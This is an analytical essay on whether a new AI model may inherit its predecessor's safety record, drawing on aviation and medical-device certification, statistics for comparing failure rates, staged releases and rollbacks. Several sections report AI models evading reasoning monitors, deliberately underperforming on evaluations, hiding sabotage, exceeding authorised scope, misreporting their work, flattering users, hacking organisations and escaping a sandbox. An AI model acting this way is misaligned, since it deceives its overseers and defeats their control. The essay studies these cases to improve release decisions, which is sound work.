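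A change to an aircraft is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. The FAA must also consider a change together with earlier ones. But the manufacturer does not have to certify the whole aircraft again. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the rule was never meant to require that. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything about the aircraft.

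The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous 737. The MAX's new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, and Boeing added software called MCAS to counter it.

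The FAA recognised in 2012 that the MAX was a significant change, so the aircraft had to meet current requirements unless an exception applied. Boeing got an exception for the crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. An internal presentation had proposed arguing that the cost was "not commensurate with degree of safety improvement". The FAA accepted that a modern system would be impractical, and the MAX kept largely the same warnings as older 737s.

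Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. MCAS played a critical role in both. It depended on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond.

An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes. But the process did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, how new systems worked with existing ones, or how pilots would cope. It did not require an analysis of all interactions across the aircraft.

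The inquiries disagreed about whether a new certificate would have helped. Experts told a committee set up by the US Transportation Secretary that a new certificate would not have made the aircraft safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect". MCAS was one of the listed changes, so the rule did not exempt it from review, and the inherited certificate can't explain everything that went wrong with MCAS. The case against the inherited certificate is stronger for the crew alerting system, because some experts think a modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. Even the committee wanted the FAA to consider how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and how changes add up over time.

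After the crashes, Boeing planned to connect MCAS to two sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly. It also recommended simulator training for pilots, which it had designed the MAX not to require. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. But as of August 2026, the text of the changed product rule still covers only the change and the areas it affects, and still has the exception for impractical requirements.

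### The case for inherited approval

The main argument for these routes is that regulators could not review every product from scratch. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA evaluated 13,199 510(k) submissions for lower-risk devices, compared with 217 original applications for premarket approval, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. Requiring full reviews for all of them would have multiplied the number of original applications by about 60. Even Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program* accepts that the route has brought many potentially lifesaving devices to patients.

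A fuller review also does not guarantee a safer product. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. This is probably because the riskiest devices need premarket approval, not because of the review itself. But when Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 high-risk devices with this approval, they found that most of the device and trial characteristics they could observe did not predict recalls. They concluded that monitoring after release was critical, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*.

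An analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost Boeing about $10 billion, and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. A derivative also keeps parts that have proved reliable over decades. New designs, like derivatives, have had serious faults. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires, and investigators found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later found the same kinds of problems with the 737 MAX, a derivative.

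### Which lessons apply to AI models

An AI developer could adopt the FDA's change plans without waiting for a law. Before work on Model B starts, the developer could state which changes it will make to Model A, which tests Model B must pass and what results would stop the release. It should set separate limits for rare but important groups of tasks, as the X-ray company did for portable machines.

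The developer could also record the assumptions behind A's approval, because aviation regulators treat a change to an aircraft as significant when the assumptions behind its original approval no longer hold. Suppose the developer approved A assuming a person would check each command before it ran. If customers will let B run commands unattended, the developer should reassess the risk of running commands unchecked.

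A 510(k) medical device has to match its predicate, whereas a changed aircraft has to meet current requirements unless an exception applies. The aviation approach suits AI better because attacks and tests improve quickly. B would then face the newest attacks even if A had never faced them, and the developer would have to justify any exception.

A serious incident involving A should also lead the developer to check every model that relied on A's assessment, without waiting the six months the EU Code allows for replacing a reference. The study of AI-enabled devices suggests another safeguard, a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data. For example, B might rely on A's assessment for three months, during which it would need to complete about 11,600 tasks without a serious failure to match A's upper bound.

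The rule that a developer need only reassess what a change affects is much harder to apply to AI models than to aircraft. An aircraft engineer can often list the parts that a new engine affects, although such a list can miss interactions, as it did with the 737 MAX. Retraining can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, as the experiments with insecure code showed, so an AI developer can't draw up a reliable list and has to test widely. Even an unchanged filter needs retesting if the new model words its harmful answers differently.

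The FDA allows retraining, and even automatic updates, under its plans. This is reasonable for the X-ray software because it has one task, and 2,000 varied X-rays can test that task well. The same kind of plan would suit a filter that only blocks or allows answers, since the developer can measure both kinds of error. No comparable set of cases covers everything people might ask of a general model, so a plan for Model B itself would have the same gap as a regression suite, covering only the behaviours someone had thought to include.

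## Deciding when one model is better known than the other

A developer choosing between Model A and Model B has three questions to answer: which model is probably safer, which is more certain to be safe enough, and which is better to release. People often argue as if these were one question.

B's 1,000 completed tasks are little help in deciding which model is probably safer. The chance that B has the lower failure rate is 12% with a uniform prior and no weight on A's record, and 36% with the Jeffreys prior.

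The developer can much more easily tell which model is more likely to meet its safety standard. Suppose the standard is at most 1 serious failure in 1,000 tasks. With the uniform prior, the developer can be almost certain that A meets it but only 63% sure that B does.

B can probably be the safer model and still be less certain than A to meet the safety standard. Suppose that after testing B, the developer estimates an 80% chance that it fails 0.005% of the time, half as often as A, and a 20% chance that an undiscovered fault makes it fail 0.2% of the time. B is then probably safer than A, but it has a 1 in 5 chance of missing the standard, and its expected failure rate is 0.044%, over four times A's observed rate.

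Which model is better to release also depends on how useful each one is, how much harm a failure would do and who would bear it. The less safe model may be the better release for low-stakes work, while even the safer one may not be safe enough for dangerous work.

### The case for keeping the long-tested model

Developers can guard against faults they know about. A's developer can study the model's three serious failures, but B has no failures to study. If A deleted files without permission in all three, the developer can make A ask a person before deleting anything.

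How much the guard helps depends on whether A's failures repeat. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task will bring a new kind of failure is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If A's three failures were of three different kinds, the estimate is 3 in 30,000, which equals A's whole observed failure rate, so guarding against those three would probably leave most of the risk. If all three were deletions, the estimate is zero and the guard could remove most of the risk. Three failures are too few for a precise estimate either way. The developer could also put the same guard on B, since a confirmation step outside the model works the same whichever model tries to delete the file.

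Another argument for A is that B's tests can't exclude rare, severe failures. This favors A for failure rates between about 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 333, which A's record excludes and B's does not. For much rarer failures, neither set of tests helps. A fault that appears once in a million tasks would have a 97% chance of going undetected in A's 30,000 tasks and a 99.9% chance in B's 1,000. Well-monitored public use of A could be better evidence about such faults.

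Some harms also can't be undone by rolling back to the old model, such as deleted customer records or stolen passwords. If the developer waits and B turns out to be safe, it can still release B next month. This is a good reason to wait if the delay does little harm and the developer will learn something from it. But A's failures can be irreversible too. At a million tasks a month, A's observed rate implies about 100 serious failures. If B would have had only 50, each month of waiting leads to 50 more serious failures than releasing B would.

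### The case for the new model

The new model may be safer on average, sometimes by a lot. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The new model therefore went out of bounds 0.07% of the time, down from 5.51%, a drop by a factor of almost 80. More experience with the older model would mainly have confirmed that it went out of bounds about once in 18 runs.

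That result comes from one test of one kind of misbehaviour. Successors did better than their predecessors in only seven of the 13 comparisons described earlier, so a developer has to show that its new model is safer rather than assume it.

A new model can also misbehave less often but be harder to catch. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra drew fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations undetected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that its findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 95 cases, while its successor misbehaves 50 times and monitors catch 40. Although the successor misbehaves half as often,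 monitors miss 10 of its cases, compared with 5 of the old model's.

The old model's publicised weaknesses are only a limited argument for choosing the new one. Developers can test against known attacks, as OpenAI did when it checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and the new model's advantage will probably shrink once attackers start working on it.

Waiting also means losing the newer model's benefits in the meantime. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla classified as high-severity and has started to fix. Without the model, those flaws might have stayed open for longer. But it also helped researchers develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and an attacker could use it the same way. The limited first release could still give vetted defenders much of the benefit.

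The last argument for B is that no model can gain a record of ordinary use until people use it. This is equally true of a dangerous model, so the argument supports giving B some use, for example through a staged release, rather than replacing A for everyone at once.

Supporters of B may suspect the developer of status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. The developer can check by imagining that B is in service with its record of 1,000 tasks, and that A is the proposed replacement, with lower benchmark scores and 3 failures in 30,000 tasks. If the developer would switch to A, its preference is based on the evidence, but if it would keep B, the bias seems real.

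Keeping the current model can still be reasonable if switching is expensive, for example because customers have tuned their prompts to it. The developer should then give that as its reason rather than claim that the current model is safer. A company is also likely to be biased toward the new model if it has just spent heavily on it and competitors are about to release theirs.

### How much more useful Model B would have to be

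The developer can weigh some of these arguments against each other by estimating costs. Suppose a serious failure costs $10,000 on average. With a uniform prior, A's average failure rate is 4/30,002, so its failures cost about $1.33 per task. The cost for B depends on how much weight the developer gives A's record when estimating B's failure rate, as in the power prior. On expected cost, B is the better choice if

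extra value of B per task > $10,000 × (B's failure rate − A's failure rate)

| Weight on A's record | B's average failure rate | Cost of B's failures per task | Extra value B needs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100% | $9.98 | $8.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.032% | $3.25 | $1.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.016% | $1.56 | $0.23 |

If B saves a customer three minutes per task and the customer's time is worth $40 an hour, B is worth $2 more per task than A. That is enough to justify choosing B at a weight of 0.1 or 0.5, but far too little at a weight of zero. Two developers could agree on every test result and on the cost of a failure, yet make opposite decisions because they disagree about how similar the models are.

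B's 1,000 tasks without a failure don't prove that it never fails. Using the observed failure rates would assume otherwise, so A's failures would cost $1 per task and B's would cost nothing. The developer would then release B even if it were slightly less useful than A. The prior also matters. With the Jeffreys prior and no weight on A's record, the extra value B needs falls from $8.65 to $3.83.

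The calculation also adds together gains and losses that affect different people. The customer gains the three minutes, while a deleted database may hold the records of people who never chose to use B. If the developer counts only its own revenue and legal costs, it will probably underestimate the harm of a failure.

### When a failure can be catastrophic

An average cost of $10,000 may leave out a small chance of an enormous loss. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 serious failures is a catastrophe costing $1 billion. This adds $10,000 to the average cost of a serious failure, so B needs twice as much extra value. If the chosen model performs 12 million tasks a year, the figures are:

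| Model and weight on A's record | Extra value B needs per task | Chance of a catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | | 1.6% |
| B, weight 0 | $17.29 | 11% |
| B, weight 0.1 | $3.83 | 3.8% |
| B, weight 0.5 | $0.46 | 1.9% |

A developer that considers only expected cost would release B at zero weight if B were worth $20 more per task, despite an 11% chance of a catastrophe within a year. That may be acceptable if the loss is purely financial and someone can pay for it. It is much harder to defend if the catastrophe would kill people, because saving other customers time does not compensate the victims.

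A fixed safety threshold is a limit on risk that no benefit can override. If the limit is a 2% chance of a catastrophe per year, A passes, but B passes only if the developer gives A's record enough weight when estimating B's risk. B's estimated risk is 1.9% at a weight of 0.5 and 2.2% at a weight of 0.3. The developer probably can't show that 0.5 is more accurate than 0.3, so it could pick the weight that allows the release it wants. If the limit were 1%, neither model would pass, and the developer would have to restrict or withdraw A as well.

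Under a worst-case rule, the developer chooses the model whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome for both models is a catastrophe, the rule doesn't favor either one. The developer could instead compare the highest plausible failure rates. Leaving catastrophes aside, failures at B's upper bound of 0.3% would cost $30 per task. If we treat A's observed rate of 1 in 10,000 as exact, its failures cost $1 per task, so B has to be worth $29 more per task to make up the difference.

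Minimax regret is a milder rule that minimises the largest loss the developer could suffer from making the wrong choice. Suppose B is worth *v* dollars more per task. If the developer keeps A and B would never have failed, it loses *v* + 1 dollars per task. If it releases B and B fails 0.3% of the time, it loses 29 − *v* dollars per task. The two losses are equal when *v* is 14, so B has to be worth at least $14 more per task. This is about half of what the worst-case rule requires, but well above the $8.65 from expected cost at zero weight.

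For harms that nothing could make up for, the developer should first apply a fixed threshold, then choose among the models that pass by expected cost. It will still need other evidence about catastrophes, because the share of serious failures that are catastrophic is a guess. If that share were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the extra value B needs at zero weight would rise from $17.29 to $95.11. Running more ordinary tasks would hardly improve the guess, but testing whether the model has the ability and opportunity to cause a particular disaster would help more.

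### When further testing is worth the delay

More tests help a release decision only if some result would change it. Suppose that B is worth $5 more per task than A, failures cost $10,000 on average, and the developer gives A's record no weight. B would have to be worth $8.65 more per task to be the better choice, so the developer would keep A. If B completed another 100 tasks without a failure, it would still have to be worth $7.74 more. The developer would keep A whatever those tasks showed, so it has no reason to run them for this decision alone. It would take about 580 more tasks without a failure to make B the better choice.

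If B were tested on another 1,000 tasks, it would have about an even chance of completing them without a failure. That result would reduce the extra value B needs to $3.66, so releasing it would gain $1.34 per task. If B failed even once, the developer would keep A and lose nothing by having tested. The expected gain from testing, called the value of information, is therefore half of $1.34, or $0.67 for each task done after the decision.

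Suppose the test takes a week, the chosen model performs 250,000 tasks a week, and the decision lasts for 12 weeks after the test. The table compares the expected gain with the loss from waiting, leaving out the cost of the test.

| Extra value of B per task | Better choice without more tests | Expected gain from testing | Cost of waiting a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Keep A | $2.0 million | None |
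| $10 | Release B | $6.5 million | $0.3 million |
| $20 | Release B | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |

At $5, waiting costs nothing because customers would have stayed with A anyway. At $10, the decision is close, and a bad test result could prevent an expensive mistake. At $20, B would have to fail at least four times on the new tasks for the developer to prefer A. The chance of that is only about 6%, so releasing B immediately is better.

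The possibility of a catastrophe can make testing worthwhile even at $20, but only if the test could reveal the danger. Frequent releases make testing less worthwhile. If a newer model will replace B after four weeks instead of 12, the gain from testing falls by two thirds, while the loss from a week's delay stays the same.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to choose between a known model and a more capable successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release Astra in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

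GPT-6.1 Astra was better at long tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is fully done. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope. The model sometimes carried on without asking the user, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. The other tested whether it was honest about its work, and it did not always say accurately what it had and hadn't done.

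Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting limits and continuing when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra became both more persistent and worse at staying in scope, which fits the earlier suggestion that persistent agents have more chances to leave their assigned task. OpenAI had not yet established the cause, but it planned to investigate, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

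Safety may not have been the only consideration. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites, and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without independently approved safety standards. A release that week could have hurt the company politically. But OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference, where it has announced new products before, so it also had a commercial reason to go ahead.

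Jain's stated reason was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. This is an absolute standard, which a model can meet or miss regardless of how its predecessor did. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra, a relative standard, also counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, so the decision doesn't show which standard OpenAI would have followed if the two had led to different decisions.

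They can disagree in two ways:

| | Meets the bar | Misses the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the predecessor | Both standards allow release | Only the relative standard allows release |
| Less safe than the predecessor | Only the absolute standard allows release | Neither standard allows release |

Suppose the bar is at most 1 serious failure in 20,000 tasks, and we somehow know that A fails once in 10,000 and B once in 15,000. If the developer applies the bar only to new models, it will hold back B and leave customers with A, which fails more often. To be consistent, it has to restrict A too, or admit that the bar is a target for new models and not a minimum for safe use. Now suppose B fails once in 25,000 tasks and A once in 30,000. A rule that a new model must be at least as safe as the old one would block B, even though B meets the bar and might be much more useful.

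A later release gives some evidence about OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 50 days after the company confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1. The card, as quoted by thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI could not have released GPT-6.2 Astra if it had required a new model to be at least as good as its predecessor in every respect. It probably used an absolute bar, allowed a margin, or weighed losses against gains.

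The report of omitted obstacles is awkward for OpenAI because poor reporting was one of its two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2's reporting may have been much better than GPT-6.1's, but OpenAI would need to publish both models' results on the same tests to show that it held them to the same standard.

The delay turned out to be short. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra during October as planned, customers would have had it for about two to seven weeks before GPT-6.2 replaced it. OpenAI did not know in September how long the repair would take, but because it could repair the model and release it later, holding it back was a much smaller loss than abandoning the work.

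### When the predecessor's own safety is disputed

A developer's finding that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor is reassuring only if the predecessor is safe enough. People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is. OpenAI considers it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more resistant to jailbreaks. But OpenAI also rates its cybersecurity capability as Critical, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points to its unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulation. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that the evidence does not justify several of OpenAI's claims about the model, including those about its inability to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

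On 22 September, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because the tests had been set up wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone who compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the scores in the original card would have used an outdated baseline.

Comparing a new model with a disputed predecessor can still make sense. People are already using the old model, so holding back the new one does not remove the old one's risks. If the new model takes over the same tasks and is no worse, the total risk does not rise. This is a good argument for switching, but not for regarding either model as safe. If the old model's true failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, finding that the new model is no worse leaves the same uncertainty about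 the new one. The argument also fails if customers give the new model more work or wider permissions.

A model's release shows that its developer judged the risk acceptable with the evidence it had at the time, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. According to Engadget, OpenAI has written that the AI industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company that believes this should be reluctant to treat its latest model as the standard for the next one.

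For a disputed risk, the developer should set an absolute limit and report how the new model compares with more than one earlier model. For example, a successor that carried out an unauthorised attack in 20% of runs of AISI's simulation would improve on Astra, which did so in 29.2%, but would attack about three times as often as Sol.

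## Releasing the new model in steps while the old one stays available

In a staged release, the developer keeps Model A in service, gives Model B a small share of the work, and increases that share only if the results so far are good. If they are bad, the developer rolls back by withdrawing B and restoring A.

### What each step can show

The safest way to start is with shadow testing, in which the developer sends B a copy of the requests that users make to A. The developer stores B's answers without showing them to users or carrying out anything B proposes, and can then compare both models on real requests. But a user's next message responds to A's answer, so the copy tests B fairly for only one turn. Similarly, if B is working as an agent and asks for a list of files, it can't continue until something returns one, and a simulated list might reveal that it's being tested. Users can't report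 problems with answers they never see, so reviewers have to find the failures themselves.

The developer can then give B to a small random share of users, say 1%, while the rest stay with A. This A/B test lets the developer also observe whole conversations and users' reactions. Because users are assigned at random, other differences between the two groups should mostly even out. If customers send a million tasks a month, B would get about 10,000 of them. The test can't reveal harms that the developer doesn't measure. It may also provide little evidence about attackers, who have less reason to study a model that only one account in a hundred can use.

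The developer can also expand B's permissions in steps. At first B might read files but not change them, or propose commands that a person has to approve. If the developer records the commands that people reject, it can count dangerous proposals before any of them does damage. But the approvers may become careless after hundreds of harmless requests, and the test doesn't show how B would use permissions it doesn't have.

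Trusted testers can look for problems that ordinary users would miss. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to such testers in 2026 because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly, according to Scientific American. Vetted testers are unlikely to behave like criminals or confused beginners, so their results are better evidence of the model's abilities than of how well its safeguards stop misuse. Holding a model at this step can also shrink a company's lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

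A wider release, perhaps to 10% of users and then to half, tests B on more tasks, and more varied ones, than any earlier step can. The developer can then find a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks, but only after it has affected someone. The developer should also keep a small random group on A for a while, because once everyone has B, there is nobody left to compare them with.

### A schedule for Model B

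Suppose the developer decides that no step may risk more than 3 serious failures on average, even if B's true failure rate is as high as its current upper bound. By the rule of three, *n* tasks without a failure give an upper bound of 3/*n*, so

tasks allowed in the next step = 3 / (3/*n*) = *n*

Each step without a failure doubles B's record.

| Step | Clean tasks so far | Upper bound before the step | Tasks allowed | Upper bound if the step is clean |
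|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 1,000 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 | 0.075% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.075% | 4,000 | 0.038% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.038% | 8,000 | 0.019% |

After four clean steps, B's bound is tighter than A's 0.026%, although B has done 16,000 tasks and A 30,000.

The limit of 3 failures is an average. If B's true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be a 35% chance of more than 3 failures in the first step. But the developer would very probably notice the problem, because B would have only a 5% chance of completing the step without a failure.

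Statisticians usually have to correct for repeated checks, because each check gives a bad model another chance to look good by luck. This schedule needs no correction as long as B has no failures, because a model reaches a later check only by passing all the earlier ones.

B may well fail at some point even if it is a good model. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the same as A's observed rate, a rule that ended the release at the first serious failure would still have a 78% chance of rejecting it during the 15,000 new tasks. The developer should instead pause, find the cause and recalculate, unless the failure is serious enough on its own to justify withdrawing B.

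Suppose B fails once during step 2. The Poisson calculation used for A then gives an upper bound of 4.74/4,000, or 0.12%, instead of the 0.075% it would give with no failures. The next step shrinks from 4,000 tasks to about 2,500, and B needs four more steps without a failure, instead of two, to get below A's bound. If the developer retrains B to remove the fault, fewer of the 4,000 tasks will count towards the retrained version.

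The schedule doesn't work for catastrophes, because a developer can't accept a few of them the way it might accept three deleted folders. If it accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per step, and all it knows is B's upper bound of 0.3%, even a single task could carry three times that risk. The schedule is also unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophic fault. A fault that appears once in a million tasks has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16,000. For these harms, the developer needs to test directly what B can do and whether the safeguards stop it.

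Delayed harms are a problem because the steps can be so short. At a million tasks a month, customers send 15,000 tasks in about 11 hours, but a security flaw that B writes into a program may cause no trouble for months. If failures take 30 days on average to be discovered, with the same chance of discovery each day, the developer will know about only 11% of the failures from a week-long step by the time it ends. The developer should therefore set a minimum length for each step as well as a number of tasks, and have experts examine a sample of work that nobody has complained about.

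A clean record also applies only to the powers B had at the time, because a model that behaves well under tight limits might behave differently with more freedom. The developer should start a new schedule for each new power, with a person approving each action at first. Even then, B may act differently once its actions no longer need approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone, but still had to withdraw it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

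OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). In it, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and explains how the update got through the company's review.

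The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests, which use prepared questions rather than live users, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the good test results, despite the testers' impressions.

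Those numbers were less independent than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the A/B test used the same kind of rating to judge it. People often like flattery, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in the test. Testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

OpenAI also released the model too quickly for monitoring to limit how many people it reached. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

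ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of them until Sunday, at most about 25 million people would have received it, and they could still have produced plenty of complaints. OpenAI would have needed to read those complaints rather than only count the ratings.

The company's Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

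OpenAI said it would make several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release.
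- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it would have let the testers' doubts stop this update. Volunteers might have enjoyed the flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did. New tests for sycophancy would probably have caught this fault, but the next fault may be one that nobody measures.

### What a rollback requires

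OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and could serve it to everyone. To do this, a developer has to keep the whole old system, as with a fixed ancestor, and have enough hardware to run it for every user. If the developer has moved nine tenths of the old model's hardware to the new one, the old model can handle only a tenth of the work until the developer moves some back.

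The time a rollback takes also matters. Suppose B handles all of a million tasks a month and fails seriously on 0.3% of them, its upper bound. A one-day rollback like OpenAI's would allow about 100 additional serious failures, or about five if B handled only 5% of the tasks. Before the first step, the developer should practise the rollback, decide which results would trigger it and name someone who can order it at night or on a weekend.

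Customers can protect themselves if the developer lets them pin a version, which means requesting one exact version that stays the same until they choose another. A hospital could keep using A while it runs its own tests on B, but it would also keep any of A's faults that were fixed in B. The developer should therefore warn pinned customers about serious faults and be able to withdraw a dangerous version.

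Pinning only works while the old version is available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The two models were not interchangeable for those users, but their objections were not evidence that GPT-4o was safer. Some people may have missed it for the same agreeable manner that had caused trouble in April. If OpenAI had kept both models available for a time, it could have learned that some users did not find them interchangeable before it removed GPT-4o.

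Developers retire old models mainly because running them is expensive. Anthropic says in its commitments on retiring models that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. The company has recently released a new Opus model about every two months, so keeping each one available for a year would mean running about six at once.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It can therefore bring back a retired model for research or later comparisons. A rollback might not be quick, though, because the company would still have to find hardware for the model and set it up again.

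A developer can decide when to retire A by estimating how long failures in B will take to discover. If that takes 30 days on average, as in the earlier example, the developer will discover about 63% of the failures from B's first day within a month and 95% within three months. If it retires A after one month, it may learn of a serious fault in B too late to switch back. Keeping A for three months would be safer, though much more expensive for a large model.

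A rollback can't undo harm B has already done, and it does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Roetzer, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, called this a problem with open models when commenting on the GPT-4o episode. A developer that plans to publish B's weights should finish its staged release while it still controls every copy, even though people may later remove the safeguards it tested.

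### Use inside the company

A developer's staff often use a new model at work before the public gets it, and this use can be extensive. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Internal use is good evidence of how the new model handles programming and other long tasks. The developer can record everything, and its staff know how to report a fault. But employees are a poor sample of the public, and few of them will ask a model for medical advice or try to misuse it.

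A model can also harm outsiders before its release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases from 2026 in which models broke into other companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A staged release should therefore start before wider internal use, with a small group of staff, limited permissions and close monitoring.

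Outsiders are beginning to examine the period of internal use. According to thezvi, Apollo Research will assess claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during this period. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Internal use carries another risk when the model helps build its successor. If B adds a subtle fault to the code that trains the next model, switching the company's staff back to A won't remove it. According to KTVU, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. When a new model contributes to the next one faster, people have less time to find such a fault.

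### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Amodei proposed a delay for this kind of work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on developers' choices, including whether they will hold back a model when something looks wrong.

After training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, and the company may later lengthen it. During the 14 days, staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The wait therefore restricts less than the legal minimum annawang proposed, which would also bar ordinary internal work such as writing product code.

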